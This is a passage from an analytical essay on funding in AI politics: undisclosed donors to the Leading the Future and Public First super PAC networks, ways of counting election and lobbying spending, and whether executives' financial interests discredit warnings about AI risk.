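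200 × $50,000 = $10 million.

The method would produce the same $10 million figure even if every presenter mocked the warning or the warning frightened customers away. It measures how much airtime the executive received, but the marketing claim is about what the executive gained.

Critics often say that talk of existential risk helps AI companies attract investment. Swoboda and colleagues examined this argument and noted that funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They saw no evidence that such talk had caused the growth. A simpler explanation, they argued, is that ChatGPT attracted investors and made people more worried about AI.

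The philosopher David Thorstad makes a subtler argument. He thinks technology companies talk about existential risk to appear safety-minded, which reduces the pressure on them to fix present harms. A company could get this benefit without spending anything, so financial records could neither confirm nor refute his argument. Private documents would be more useful. If executives warned the public of extinction while telling colleagues that the idea was nonsense, internal emails could show it, and lawsuits sometimes make such emails public. Altman's 2015 email to Musk is one of the few private documents available.

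### How much money has no named donor

The share of election money that comes from unnamed donors depends on which total is used. Federal filings by the two main AI networks give the narrowest estimate.

Citation Needed puts the Leading the Future network's receipts at $80.8 million, but this probably counts $5 million twice. NOTUS reported that Think Big, one of the network's super PACs, had received $5.5 million by the end of 2025, and that only $500,000 of it came from outside the network. Without the repeated sum, the network received about $75.8 million, almost all from donors it named. The Public First super PACs received about $29 million, of which $24.3 million came from unnamed donors through Public First Action. The share from unnamed donors was therefore

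$24.3 million ÷ ($75.8 million + $29 million) ≈ 23%.

All of that 23% is on the side that wants more regulation, but Leading the Future has hidden money too. It said its network began 2026 with $70 million in cash, whereas its three super PACs reported about $49.7 million between them. The other $20.3 million was presumably in its nonprofit, Build American AI, or in committees that don't report to federal regulators. At most $5 million of it could have come from a gift that Leading the Future had disclosed. Adding the remaining $15.3 million gives

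($24.3 million + $15.3 million) ÷ ($104.8 million + $15.3 million) ≈ 33%.

The broadest estimate adds up what the networks say they have raised. Leading the Future reports over $140 million, and Public First Action's total is about $100 million if Anthropic's July gift is added to the June figure. Known donors, including Anthropic, account for about $120 million of this $240 million, so about half has no publicly known donor. The $240 million estimate is probably too high, because announced totals can include unpaid pledges.

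A reasonable range is therefore a quarter to a half. Any of these estimates could be too high or too low, because the nonprofits choose what to announce. NOTUS explains that a nonprofit can run advertisements praising or criticising a candidate's record on AI and, if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", only has to report its total income to the tax authorities once a year.

These advertisements can cost a lot. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the group announced the project in July 2026 to win conservatives over to AI safeguards. The $15 million is about twice what the network's Republican super PAC had spent on candidates by October. A network can also give money to an outside group. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker, cites a Punchbowl News report that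 Public First Action gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC that was opposing a candidate in San Francisco. A tally of the Public First super PACs would not include that gift.

### Counting the same election money three ways

Even where the sums are known, how much the AI industry spent depends on how one classifies the Public First network. Campaign Legal Center counts gifts from both Anthropic and OpenAI's executives as industry money, and Sledge also treats the two networks as parts of one lobby. But Transformer's tracker labels the Public First network "pro-safety".

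Leading the Future's network made $37.6 million in independent expenditures. On the other side, Transformer counted $18.49 million by Jobs and Democracy up to 1 December. Citation Needed's latest available figure for Defending Our Values is $7.4 million, from October. The Public First super PAC made no independent expenditures of its own. The two networks together therefore spent

$37.6 million + $18.5 million + $7.4 million = $63.5 million.

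This is slightly more than totals based on Citation Needed alone, mostly because of Alex Bores's primary in New York. Transformer shows $15.0 million in support for him and Citation Needed shows $13.2 million, so the $15 million that Stan reported may well be right.

The table divides the $63.5 million in three ways. The last row is based on the assumption that the Public First super PACs spent money from each kind of donor in proportion to what they received. About 84% of the money they received came from Public First Action, 13% from employees of AI companies, and 3% from other people and groups.

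| How Public First's spending is counted | Industry money | Risk-side or other money | Donors unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| As risk-side money | $37.6 million (59%) | $25.9 million (41%) | |
| As industry money | $63.5 million (100%) | $0 | |
| By disclosed donors | $41.0 million (65%) | $0.8 million (1%) | $21.7 million (34%) |

The AI industry's share in the last row would be 65% if none of the unknown donors worked in the industry and 99% if all of them did. According to Brad Carson, some of them do.

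Each row measures something different. The first covers what the spending was for, and shows that the side favouring light regulation spent about one and a half times as much as the other. The last covers where the money came from. The middle row is useful for arguing about whether one industry has too much influence over elections, but it doesn't show that the two networks were fighting each other. For the Bores primary, it combines the money spent to elect Bores and the money spent to defeat him into a single sum of about $23 million.

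The middle row is therefore a poor test of whether the industry promotes fear of AI for profit. A critic who uses it to show that the industry is buying elections, then cites Public First as proof that the industry wants regulation, is using "the industry" in two different senses.

The first row has a weakness too. It puts the two networks' spending on opposite sides, but they backed the same candidate in at least one race. By June, Defending Our Values had spent about $808,000 supporting Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma, and Leading the Future's Republican super PAC had spent about $221,000 supporting him.

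### Money spent and influence gained

In the race where the AI networks spent the most, the candidate with more of their money behind him lost, so spending is not the same as influence. A good record of wins would not prove influence either. All five candidates backed by AI super PACs won their primaries on 19 May 2026, which the anonymous tracker called a "clean sweep". But one of them, Andy Barr of Kentucky, had President Trump's endorsement and won by 64% to 28%, so he would very likely have won without the AI money.

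PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which covers outside spending by all kinds of groups, shows that how successful this spending looks depends on the measure. The side with more outside money won 230 of the 332 two-candidate races with a declared result, or 69%, but only 44% of the $3.2 billion spent on general elections backed winners. The figures differ because some of the most expensive races went to the side that spent less. One committee spent $181.9 million on a single race and lost. The 69% figure doesn't show that spending more causes a side to win, since donors often give to candidates who already look likely to win.

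Money can also have influence before anyone spends it. Sledge describes a model that AI groups took from the cryptocurrency industry, in which a committee collects a huge fund to punish opponents and reward allies. If such a committee threatened to spend $1 million against any legislator who sponsored a certain bill, and ten legislators dropped their plans to sponsor it, the committee would have had considerable influence without making any independent expenditures. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing legislators whom a committee threatened with similar ones whom it did not, but they would have to know about the threats.

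### Why lobbying and grant totals do not add up

Whether the industry appears to outspend the funders of AI risk work depends on which industry spending is counted. Eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the main funders of AI risk work gave about $566 million, more than five times as much. But Anthropic alone had operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 31 times what those funders gave in all of 2025.

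Lobbying money pays mostly for contact with officials and the preparation for it. Grant money pays mostly for researchers, their computers and their training, and much of it never gets near a legislator. American tax law also limits how much lobbying a charity can do, so risk-focused nonprofits could not simply redirect all their grants to Washington. If 2% of the $566 million paid for lobbying, the sum would be about $11 million, roughly a tenth of the technology companies' total. (The 2% is invented. Nobody has published the real share.)

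Adding totals also counts transferred money more than once. Public First (2026) reported receipts of $4.9 million by the end of June, and Jobs and Democracy reported receiving $4.05 million from Public First. If Jobs and Democracy then spent the $4.05 million on advertisements, a total of all receipts and spending would count it three times.

The records also cover different lengths of time. A lobbying report covers three months of spending, but a funder may announce a three-year grant as a single sum. A fair comparison would require choosing one activity, such as paying people to meet legislators, and tracing what each side spent on it in the same period. The result would be narrower than a grand total, but it would describe something both sides do.

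### Mostly American records

The most detailed records come from Washington because American law requires them. Organisations on the European Union's lobbying register estimate their yearly lobbying costs, usually as a range. Britain's statutory register covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so it leaves out companies' own lobbyists. It also doesn't require spending figures. China has no comparable public register, although its developers make the leading open models. American records are incomplete too, since state disclosure rules vary and Meta's $40 million went to state races.

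The pattern in the American spending figures is not evidence of how AI companies behave everywhere, because a company can want different things in different places. OpenAI was asking for lighter duties under the EU's AI Act at about the same time that Altman proposed licences to the US Senate. A spending register would have shown, at best, that OpenAI was lobbying in Brussels, but not what it was asking for.

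### Who pays for a warning, and whether it is true

Even if better records proved that every executive who warned of catastrophe did it for money, that would not show whether advanced AI is dangerous. A company that sells flood insurance profits when people fear floods, but its profits don't change the risk of a flood. Rejecting a claim solely because of its source is known as the genetic fallacy.

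The origin of a claim can still be relevant when listeners have to take someone's word for it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain AI model is dangerous. A disinterested expert would warn about it with 90% probability if it were dangerous and 10% if it were not. A warning from this expert multiplies the odds by nine and takes the listener from 10% to 50%. Now suppose an executive would give the same warning with 90% probability in either case because it is good for sales. The odds are then multiplied by

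90% ÷ 90% = 1

and the listener should stay at 10%. The executive's financial interest makes the warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. A listener who responded by dropping to 2% would be making the fallacy's mistake.

Discounting the executives also doesn't weaken anyone else's evidence. The academics' signatures on the extinction statement can't prove that the risk is real, but a critic needs a separate reason to dismiss them.

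Caution about a funder is most justified when outsiders can't check the evidence. A company may be the only one able to test its own unreleased model, and it decides which results to publish. Suppose it pays for twenty honest studies, ten with alarming results and ten with reassuring ones, and promotes only the alarming ones. Every study readers see is accurate, but together they give a false impression. A company that hoped to avoid regulation could do the same with the reassuring studies.

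An author's interest in a conclusion matters less when readers can check the reasoning. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a good reason to ask whether he, Swoboda and their co-authors left out stronger arguments against worrying about extinction. They acknowledge that they examined only the three arguments they considered most popular. But they number the premises and say which ones they reject, so readers can judge each step.

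A funder's interest is usually a better reason to doubt a proposed remedy than to doubt the warning. A fire door manufacturer that says a building has too few exits may be right, and anyone can check by counting them. But its advice on which doors the law should require needs a second opinion. Similarly, a legislator could accept Anthropic's account of what its models can do, especially if outside testers confirmed it, and still ask people with no shares in the company to write the rules.
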